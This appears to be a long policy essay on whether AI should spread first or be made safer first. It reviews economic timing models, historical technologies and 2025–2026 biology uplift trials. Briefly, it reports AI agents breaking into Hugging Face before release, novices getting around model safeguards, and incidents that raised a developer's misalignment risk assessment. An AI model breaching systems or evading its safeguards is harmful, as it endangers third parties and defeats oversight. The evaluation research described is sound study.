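In each period t, a firm chooses a level ℓₜ for its technology. The level can stand for how widely the firm has deployed the technology or how far it has developed it, and it can never go down. The technology is either good or bad for the public, and nobody knows which. A higher level increases the public's gain if the technology is good and its loss if it is bad. People learn more about the technology both as the level rises and as time passes.

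The firm is keener to expand than the public would like. If the public's payoff is v, the firm's is g(v), where g is increasing and convex, with g(0) = 0. This covers a firm that gets an outsized share of the gains and one that doesn't bear all of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly what g is or how much more the firm has learned.

An *adaptive speed limit* is a cap on the level in each period, written ℓ̄ₜ. The firm pays nothing if it stays at or below the cap, and it may not go above it:

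- charge = 0 if ℓₜ ≤ ℓ̄ₜ
- charge = +∞ if ℓₜ > ℓ̄ₜ

The cap can rise but not fall, and it depends only on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets it by working out which path it would choose if it ran the technology itself. For instance, a regulator might let a company offer an AI model to 10,000 people in January and to 100,000 in April if nobody had found serious misuse by then. If somebody had, the cap would stay at 10,000. The company could always expand access more slowly than the cap allowed.

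**Theorem 1** is that this rule, φ\*, gives the public the best possible guarantee. It solves

sup over φ of [ inf over F and U of E Σₜ βᵗ⁻¹ V(μₜ, ℓ\*ₜ) ]

Here φ is any rule the regulator might use, F is what the firm may learn, and U is what the firm may want. V is the public's expected payoff in one period, given the firm's belief μₜ that the technology is good and the level ℓ\*ₜ that it chooses under the rule. For each rule, the regulator finds the kind of firm that would leave the public worst off, and then picks the rule with the least bad worst case.

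In the proof, if the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than to run the technology itself, and the cap does at least as well. If the firm knows more, it may choose to stay below the cap. Because the firm is more eager to expand than the public is, it would hold back only if it had learned something that would make the public want to hold back too.

**Theorem 2** is about whether the regulator will keep its word. A rule φ is *time-consistent* if the regulator never reaches a point where some new rule φ′ is clearly better. That is, after any history, there is no φ′ for which

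W(φ′; F, U) ≥ W(φ; F, U) for every F and U, with > for at least one

where W is the public's expected payoff from then on, given what the regulator knows. If the technology has a finite number of levels, φ\* is the only rule that is time-consistent and also gives the guarantee in Theorem 1. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to give in later may change its behavior now to influence the next rule.

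In the model so far, waiting only provides information. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend it so that a bad technology can also become good over time, through better laws, vaccines or AI safety research. This happens at a rate λ(ℓ, t), which stays the same or falls as the level ℓ rises, because harm is harder to fix once a technology is widespread. Both theorems still hold, with a cap that takes the mitigation into account.

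These theorems support a form of stepwise release, but they don't determine how high the first step should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should lie, who should set them and how to enforce them. In June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they wrote that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful AI had not caused significant harm.

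Whether the regulator caps the number of outside users or the technology's capabilities also matters a great deal, because a cap on users would leave a company free to use its AI model internally without limit. Because the level in these equations can never go down, the equations fit open weights better than a service the developer can withdraw.

### Bostrom's case for a fast approach and a brief pause

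With superintelligence, the catastrophe could kill everyone. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers what would then be best for people alive today, leaving out future generations. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die before long unless medicine improves enormously. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness and rejects the usual comparison to Russian roulette.

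His most quoted number comes from a short calculation. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. A superintelligence that went well might keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which is about 0.07% a year, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

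x < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, but many people who want to wait don't want to do so forever.

Bostrom therefore adds safety progress. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as researchers work, while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

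(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the risk is already below this level, the best time is now.

Suppose that a launch today would carry a 50% risk, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of whatever risk remains. These starting numbers are invented, but Bostrom's formulas turn them into waiting times:

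| Assumptions | Best wait | Risk of killing everyone at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 9.4 years | 19% |
| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Each extra year of life is also worth less than the last | About 8.5 years | About 20% |

Discounting lengthens the wait because most of the reward is centuries away, while the risk of dying at launch is near. Raising the quality of life after launch shortens the wait again. The last row uses *concave utility*, meaning that ten more years are worth more to somebody who would otherwise live for 30 than to somebody who would otherwise live for 1,390. A person with such preferences is less willing to risk an ordinary life for a chance at a very long one. Bostrom takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics.

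Long waits make sense only when safety progress is slow but still fast enough to justify waiting. In the simplest version of the model, with the same 50% starting risk, the best wait is zero if researchers remove only 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. The best wait is 9.4 years if they remove 10% each year, 3.9 years if they remove 50%, and 1.7 years if they remove 90%.

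In reality, nobody can launch superintelligence today, and safety research won't advance at a steady rate. Bostrom therefore splits the time before launch into two phases. In the first, developers are still building the system, and safety researchers have to work with weaker ones. In the second, the system exists but its developers have not yet fully deployed it. Researchers can now study the system itself and use it to help with their work, so he expects very fast progress for some weeks or months and fast progress for about another year. He expects progress to slow after that because the easy problems are solved.

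On these assumptions, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years once the system exists. It can even be worth speeding up the first phase to reach the more productive second phase sooner. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Carlsmith and the AI Futures Project also want most of the delay to come late, so this part of the advice is less unusual than the 97%. But the result follows largely from the assumption that safety work goes best once the system exists. It also depends on the less obvious assumption that the system can cause the catastrophe only when its developers launch it. During the pause, the developers would be running an extremely capable system internally, and the Hugging Face break-in has already shown that AI systems can do harm before they are released.

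A further version adds safety tests. The planner starts out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best launch date then depends on the results, so the planner launches soon if the system keeps passing and keeps working on it if it keeps failing. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

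Bostrom doesn't recommend a particular policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong. For example, a government might exempt the military, or a short pause might become permanent. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use some of its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new authority and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week training delay was a small step of this kind, though it came before training rather than after.

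### Who counts, and who gets asked

The most important objection is that the calculation leaves out future generations. If superintelligence kills everybody, those generations will never exist, and the calculation assigns no loss to this.

Bostrom mentions a 2021 model by D. Binder based on humanity's survival instead of individual life expectancy. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise the chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it. In the invented case from the table, with Carlsmith's figure of 0.1% a year for threats other than AI, the best wait rises from 9 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 19% to just under 1%.

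Even modest concern for later generations has a large effect. In this case, if people alive today were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make the launch safer, they would wait nearly 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the calculation also ignores what living people want. It counts mainly how long and how well they live, but many of them care about what happens after their deaths. He guesses that most people would think it crazy to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He also finds it shocking that the paper he is criticizing says nothing about consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a risk.

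The objection about consent is strong because a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would rather live out an ordinary life. Surgery is a misleading comparison, since a patient decides about his or her own body.

Bostrom notes that the risk can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, the simplest calculation treats a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each as roughly break-even. Very few people would agree to such a launch. The version with concave utility is more cautious, but it still values the outcome for an average person and gives no special weight to the fact that most people would die for the benefit of a few.

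Other critics point out that death is not the worst possible outcome, since a small group that controlled a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude. They also complain that the paper treats medical progress without superintelligence as a side issue. Bostrom does consider it, and thinks waiting 50 years might make sense if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would soon fall by 90%. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, even though it could provide much of the benefit at far lower risk.

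Bostrom has replied that the narrow focus on existing people may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, though not the whole of it, and that it is worth working out what each part implies. He adds that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. That is true, but spending less on future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any exist.

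Bostrom argues that people's concern for one another roughly cancels out. Grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and the young may want an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. This argument applies only to relatives who are already alive.

Häggström calls the paper's stated restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause, because it lets Bostrom tell critics that he was only working out what one perspective implies, not recommending a policy. That restriction greatly affects the conclusion. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that if all possible future people count, even a very long delay can be worth it when it makes extinction less likely.

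### A model in which almost no risk is acceptable

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from a calculation of the same form. They compare an economy that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI does all the work and growth reaches 30%. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is

1 − (welfare without the AI ÷ welfare with it)

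With their preferred assumptions, it is about 0.28%.

The number is so low because extra wealth soon stops making people much better off. Welfare from consumption C is

u(C) = (C^(1−θ) − 1) ÷ (1 − θ)

where a higher θ means that each extra dollar adds less. When θ is 1.5, u can never exceed 2, however rich people become. The ordinary economy then already provides about 99.7% of the welfare that the AI economy could, so there is very little to gamble for. If θ is 1, there is no ceiling, and the acceptable risk jumps to about 45%. If θ is 2, it drops to about 0.001%. The empirical estimates that Growiec and Prettner cite mostly favor a θ above 1, but they come from individuals' ordinary economic choices, and it is doubtful whether they apply to human extinction. The authors urge caution about this themselves.

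They also ask how much people should pay to remove the risk. Even with θ at 1, which favors building the AI, it would be worth permanently giving up 87.5% of all consumption to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. The figure is implausible as an actual budget, but it supports their conclusion that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

The gap between 0.28% and 97% mostly reflects how much each model assumes people gain from success, rather than a disagreement about AI. Growiec and Prettner assume that success makes people who are already fairly well off richer, while Bostrom assumes that it makes people live 35 times longer. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure aging, and who cares mainly about people alive today, should accept far more risk than someone who expects it to bring mostly wealth.

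The table sets out what each model assumes and which order comes out best.

| Model | What waiting achieves | Assumption that matters most | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | Safety work lowers the risk | How far the risk falls in a year | Wait if it falls by more than 2.5 points |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Time reveals whether there is a danger | Damage grows with capability, and some sectors can't switch back | Gradual adoption, least harmful uses first |
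| Gans | Little, unless laboratory tests work | Use reveals harm | Early adoption if people can reverse it, often partial adoption if they can't |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | Time brings information and perhaps mitigation | The firm is keener to expand than the public | Stepwise, under a cap that depends on the evidence |
| Bostrom | Safety work goes fastest once the system exists | Only living people count, and success brings very long lives | Fast development, then a brief pause before full deployment |
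| Growiec and Prettner | Not included, since spending lowers the risk | Extra wealth soon adds little to welfare | Mitigation first, or no such AI at all |

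## What earlier technologies show

The formal models need estimates of how much harm a delay prevents and how much benefit is lost by waiting. Researchers have estimated both from records for a few older technologies.

### Medicines

Drug approval is the best-established example of requiring risk mitigation before wide use. A company tests a new drug on a few volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, then usually on many more, comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment. It can't sell the drug until a regulator accepts the results.

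The most famous success of American drug approval was keeping thalidomide off the market. The sedative caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies around 1960, but few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the company for more evidence. She did not yet know about the birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia discovered them because their patients were already taking the drug, so the American delay worked partly because use in other countries revealed the danger.

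In 1962 Congress responded by requiring companies to prove that new drugs work, not only that they are safe. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the number of innovative new drugs then fell from about 50 a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year in the late 1960s. Some of the missing drugs were presumably useless ones that the law was meant to keep off the market. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) allowed for this and still found that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying bad ones. It estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

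Policymakers gave studies of this kind an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to a 1977 essay on the Cato Institute's website. New drugs were becoming rarer in other countries too, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall.

A 1992 law allows a more direct test. Under it, drug companies pay fees to the FDA, which in return promises to decide on most applications within six to ten months. In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) used approval times, withdrawals and sales to estimate the law's effects. They found that faster access was worth 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (one life-year is one more year of life for one person), while drugs that were later withdrawn caused a loss of at most 56,000. They call the second figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn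 drugs helped nobody.

The upper bound may still be far too low. The published version of the study counted harm from reports that patients, doctors and companies sent to the FDA, and for some kinds of drugs about 94% of harmful reactions go unreported. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale from 1999 to 2004. Epidemiologists who studied patients of a large Californian health plan estimated that the drug caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the United States, 44% of them fatal. If each person who died lost 16.2 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of at least 627,000 life-years, about twice the highest estimate of the life-years gained from faster review.

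An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. The figure does show that one error about a widely used product can outweigh years of good decisions. It doesn't prove that faster review was a mistake, because the FDA might also have approved Vioxx under the slower process. A count of AI harms based on voluntary reports would probably miss most of them too.

Regulators can sometimes save time without doing less testing. In 2020 companies tested Covid vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers and manufactured doses before the results were in. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval had "unprecedented net benefits".

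### Driverless cars

In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves asked how safe driverless cars should be before people can buy them. They compared a policy of allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with a policy of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They ran both through 500 scenarios, varying how fast the cars improve and how fast people buy them. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives one pair of results:

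| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | At launch |
| Share of US driving reaches 80% | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Releasing self-driving cars early saved more lives over the long term in every scenario, though in some the difference was small. Early release gives people two more decades with safer cars, and the cars improve faster because they learn from the miles they drive. Waiting saves about as many lives only if the cars can improve rapidly without wide use, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible.

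The crash record since then makes it look less implausible. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo came close to RAND's strict standard with a small fleet in a few cities, whose total mileage is less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year.

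Waymo did this analysis itself, though it used crash reports that federal rules require and that other researchers can check. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Deaths are too rare to compare yet, since at the national rate human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance.

This creates a problem for the early-release policy. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016, or roughly 1.2 for every 100 million miles. Suppose a regulator wants to confirm that a car causes 10% fewer deaths. To tell that difference from chance, the regulator would need a distance over which human drivers would cause about 350 deaths:

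350 ÷ 1.2 × 100 million ≈ 30 billion miles

Several hundred million miles of driving would be enough to show that a car causes 90% fewer deaths. The lenient standard is therefore much harder to check than the strict one, and a regulator who relied on deaths could check the lenient standard only once the cars were in wide use. Counting injuries would help, because they are more common than deaths. Consumer Watchdog's *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* quotes Kalra as saying that "no one yet knows" how to demonstrate such a level of safety.

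She also warned that public anger over one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between the two policies. So far the damage has been narrower, since Waymo kept expanding after Cruise lost its license. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that he had no influence on the report.)

Phil Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a fall in total harm is only a starting point for judging these vehicles. For example, a car that halved road deaths but hit more children would pass RAND's test, but few parents would accept it.

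### Recombinant DNA

By 1974 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. Some feared they might create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. That July, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments until somebody had assessed the risks.

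In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference center in California, and replaced the pause with rules that depended on how dangerous an experiment seemed. The rules required riskier experiments to use better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The scientists also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The feared harms did not appear, and the agency relaxed the rules in stages until most experiments were exempt by the early 1980s. In 1982 the FDA approved human insulin made by bacteria, the first medicine produced with the technique.

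The original pause lasted only seven months, and the scientists had a procedure for ending it. This is close to what Carlsmith wants for AI. But it was a pause in *research*, so it is a precedent for pacing and for limits on what companies do internally. It is little help in deciding whether the public should wait for a finished product.

It also happened under unusually favorable conditions. The scientists knew each other, many depended on the same funder, and hardly any products were on sale yet. No one can know whether the rules prevented an accident or the experiments had been safe all along.

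### Leaded gasoline

In the 1920s General Motors began promoting a lead compound that stopped car engines from knocking. In 1924 workers who made it went violently insane and died. According to the BBC's *Why did we use leaded petrol for so long?*, General Motors paid a government bureau to study the compound on the condition that the company approve the findings, and the bureau concluded it was safe. At a conference in Washington in 1925, an executive called leaded gasoline a "gift of God". Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, report that many experts warned that year of its likely effects on health.

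Companies sold leaded gasoline anyway, and *Ethyl lead gas history* finds that fifty years passed before scientific or legal challenges had any influence. Even then, health was only part of the reason for the change. Lead ruined the catalytic converters that car makers needed to clean exhaust, as the Oxford Lead Symposium recounts, and industry still fought the American health rules up to the Supreme Court. From 1976, Americans' average blood lead level fell closely in step with the use of lead in gasoline, according to *Lead in petrol* (1990). Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded gasoline for cars, in 2021.

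This history counts against letting a technology spread before addressing its risks, because the first harm appeared almost immediately but the correction took half a century. The damage to each person was gradual and hard to trace, and the companies selling the product funded scientists who defended it. Harm from AI to children's learning or to public debate could be just as slow and disputed, while a stolen password or a crashed hospital network is much easier to notice.

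### How often are the warnings wrong?

Needleman and Gee's account comes from *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the second of two collections by the European Environment Agency, an EU body. Most of its cases are warnings that governments ignored. Critics of precaution reply that governments also act on many false alarms, so the collection includes a review of false alarms.

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 alleged false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had regulated the supposed risk and later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met both conditions. Of the rest, they classified 28 as real risks and 32 as undecided. Most of the others were alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases in which critics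 had looked at only one of several risks.

Many of the 88 cases are undecided, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings turn out to be false. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as either real risks or false alarms, one in eight was a false alarm. Their definition of a false alarm is also narrow, because it leaves out rules that were far too strict for a small but real danger, which many critics of regulation complain about.

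Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that an earlier version of the review called some risks "real" without evidence that they had harmed or could harm anyone, for example by treating disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Hansen and Tickner admit that their categories are partly subjective. In their favor, most of the cases came from authors looking for excessive regulation, so the list should contain more false alarms than a random sample would.

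In 1976 the US government feared a deadly swine flu epidemic and set out to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people got the vaccine, but the epidemic never came, and by mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. Here the cautious choice was to spread a new product as fast as possible. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer. People who want to rush AI tools to every defender could make the same mistake if they don't test the tools first.

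Food irradiation kills bacteria, but the FDA approved no new uses of it for about twenty years. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner think consumers lost little because better hygiene could achieve the same thing. By the same reasoning, delaying an AI model does less harm when people can already use a similar one, and more when it could diagnose patients who have no doctor.

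### How well the comparison with AI holds

| Technology | Can the seller recall it? | Is the harm bounded? | Do trials predict use? | Can rivals copy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Yes | Mostly to patients | Largely, apart from rare side effects | Only with approval |
| Driverless cars | Yes | To people near the car | On similar roads | Slowly |
| Recombinant DNA | Not once an organism escapes | Unknown in 1974 | Unknown in 1974 | Yes, in any good laboratory |
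| Leaded gasoline | The fuel, but not the lead in the soil | No | No, the harm was too gradual | Yes, once the patent expired |
| AI as a service | Yes, but not its past answers | Depends on the capability | Partly | Often within months |
| Open-weight AI | No | Depends on the capability | Less, since users can alter it | Immediately |

When Merck withdrew Vioxx, it had to get the drug out of pharmacies and people's homes. An AI company can switch off a model on its own servers much faster, as the recall of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 illustrates. In this respect, a hosted model is a better candidate for early release than a medicine, but a developer can't recall open weights once others have downloaded them.

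RAND could add up deaths under each policy because no single car crash can kill enough people to outweigh a million saved lives. If a new car proves dangerous, regulators can take it off the road after a few crashes. The harm from many AI failures, such as bad legal advice or a faulty program, is limited in the same way, but the harm from an engineered pandemic is not. The car and drug figures don't help decide how much risk of such a pandemic is acceptable.

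A pill contains the same chemical for decades, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a trial that took as long as a drug trial would end after most people had stopped using the model. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, raises a similar problem with cars, where every software update may invalidate earlier safety experience. AI users also connect models to new tools and find uses that nobody tested.

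A drug company that tests carefully doesn't lose its market to one that skips the tests, because the law requires both to test before selling. No law requires AI companies in every country to do the same, so a company that pauses alone could fall behind its rivals, as a biology laboratory would have if it alone had stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974.

### How the choice of cases decides the answer

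Thalidomide and leaded gasoline support putting mitigation first. The gains from faster drug review and RAND's scenarios support earlier access, but they only weakly support putting diffusion first. Even RAND's lenient policy keeps a self-driving car off the market until it is safer than a human driver, and the FDA still required trials when it sped up its decisions. These two cases support a lower standard or a quicker decision. Asilomar and Waymo's city-by-city expansion support stepwise release.

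Someone who starts with the European Environment Agency's collections will probably conclude that governments act too late, because the editors mostly chose warnings that governments had ignored. An economist who starts with delayed medicines will probably conclude that governments are too cautious. Neither set of cases can show how often waiting is right, since that would require a list of new technologies drawn up before anyone knew how they turned out.

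Some harms are also easier to see than others. The European Environment Agency observes that prevention usually burdens identifiable people immediately, while the harm from doing nothing is spread out and comes later. With medicines it is often the other way around. Families who lost someone to Vioxx could sue, but a patient who dies a year before a drug is approved may never learn that it would have helped.

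No earlier technology has caused human extinction, the worst risk that people attribute to AI, and if one had, nobody would be alive to study it. The historical record is therefore useful for judging ordinary accidents and slow harms, but it can't show that the risk of extinction is small.

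## Trials and expert estimates of harm and benefit from access

Putting mitigation first is worthwhile only if access to an AI model increases harm and mitigation reduces that harm. Controlled trials can partly test this by measuring *uplift*, which is how much AI changes what people manage to do. Most trials of misuse concern biology, where one successful attack could kill a great many people.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

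Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest such trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on safe stand-ins for the steps of building a virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

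Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is compatible with AI users being anywhere from a quarter to 2.6 times as likely to finish as the others.

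Smaller measures mostly favored AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group did so about six days sooner. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the main result because they added it after seeing how few people had finished. Still, it indicates that a very large uplift for novices in mid-2025 was unlikely.

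This result surprised most forecasters. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people for forecasts, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 40%.

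The same people estimated the risk that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, meaning at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% once they knew the result. It rose to 0.7% when they supposed that a later trial had found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold increase in laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk from the original 0.3%, presumably because an attacker needs much more than laboratory skill. But an extra 0.4 percentage points would still mean 400 expected deaths a year if the outbreak killed 100,000 people, and 40,000 if it killed 10 million.

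### Why newer models may help more

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that required only a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices using them did, so the novices weren't getting all the help available.

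One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, skill people acquire by working with their hands. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the participants' conversations with the models and found another cause: the models had often given wrong advice. Some participants who seemed to have failed in the lab had started with a plan that couldn't have worked. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

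Better advice removes one reason the AI group did so poorly, but it doesn't guarantee a novice would now succeed, since the manual work remains. There seems to be no published laboratory trial of the 2026 models, so the best evidence on novices comes from models that their developers have since replaced several times.

Trials are slow compared with releases. A researcher who helped run the laboratory trial wrote for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during it. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, whereas a company typically has days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The researcher proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if one finds a problem. This would work for a model that its developer still controls, but a developer of open weights would have to wait for the trial before releasing them.

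*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small study, argues that researchers should describe how AI changes what people do instead of seeking one statistical verdict. The work of Rodriguez and colleagues is a good example of what such a description can uncover. But a company deciding whether to release a model needs a yes-or-no answer.

### What developers conclude from their own tests

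By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that its strongest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon (*System Card*, 2026). Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts an attacker would need to develop a new one.

It reached a similar judgment about the next version in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Anthropic (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, says it can offer Fable 5.2 to everyone because of its safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

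Anthropic's conclusion and the laboratory trial do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic's conclusion concerns a newer model and uses a different standard of proof. Hong and colleagues were looking for a clear effect, whereas a developer has to choose its safeguards while the effect is unclear. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's own trials were part of the reason it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protection. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

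There is much less evidence about how much safeguards reduce the danger. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information out of the models despite the safeguards. This suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 were weak, although people without training are poor judges of the information's quality. The laboratory trial didn't test safeguards, because the filters were off for everyone. Neither study ran the better test, which would give one group a model with its safeguards and another group the same model without them.

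OpenAI has started to test whether a model needs a skilled person at all. Turner quotes OpenAI's account of one exploratory test in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It measured how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra could do by itself in a simulation with harmless organisms. If models could direct automated laboratories, a novice's lack of manual skill would matter much less, but a simulation can't show that they could do so in practice. Turner stressed in an earlier post, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), that this kind of measurement is far from an estimate of real-world risk.

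All of these tests concern misuse, not misalignment. In 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low", from "very low", after incidents during its cybersecurity tests.

### Benefits in breast screening and software

In Sweden's breast screening program, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a system in which AI helped detect cancers and determined whether an examination needed one radiologist or two. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one method or the other.

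| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The higher detection rate is good evidence of a benefit, especially as false alarms did not increase. The number of cancers found between screenings is arguably a better measure, because some cancers that screening finds would never have made the woman ill. That number was 12% lower with AI, but this could easily be chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse on this measure, and it narrowly succeeded. It has not yet shown that AI screening saves lives.

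AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44% in the trial's interim results, according to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer. This reduction matters wherever radiologists are scarce.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, reports that among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference was just short of statistical significance. If it is real, a program that screens a million women a year would miss about 1,000 cancers each year that it would have found with AI, though doctors would find many of them later.

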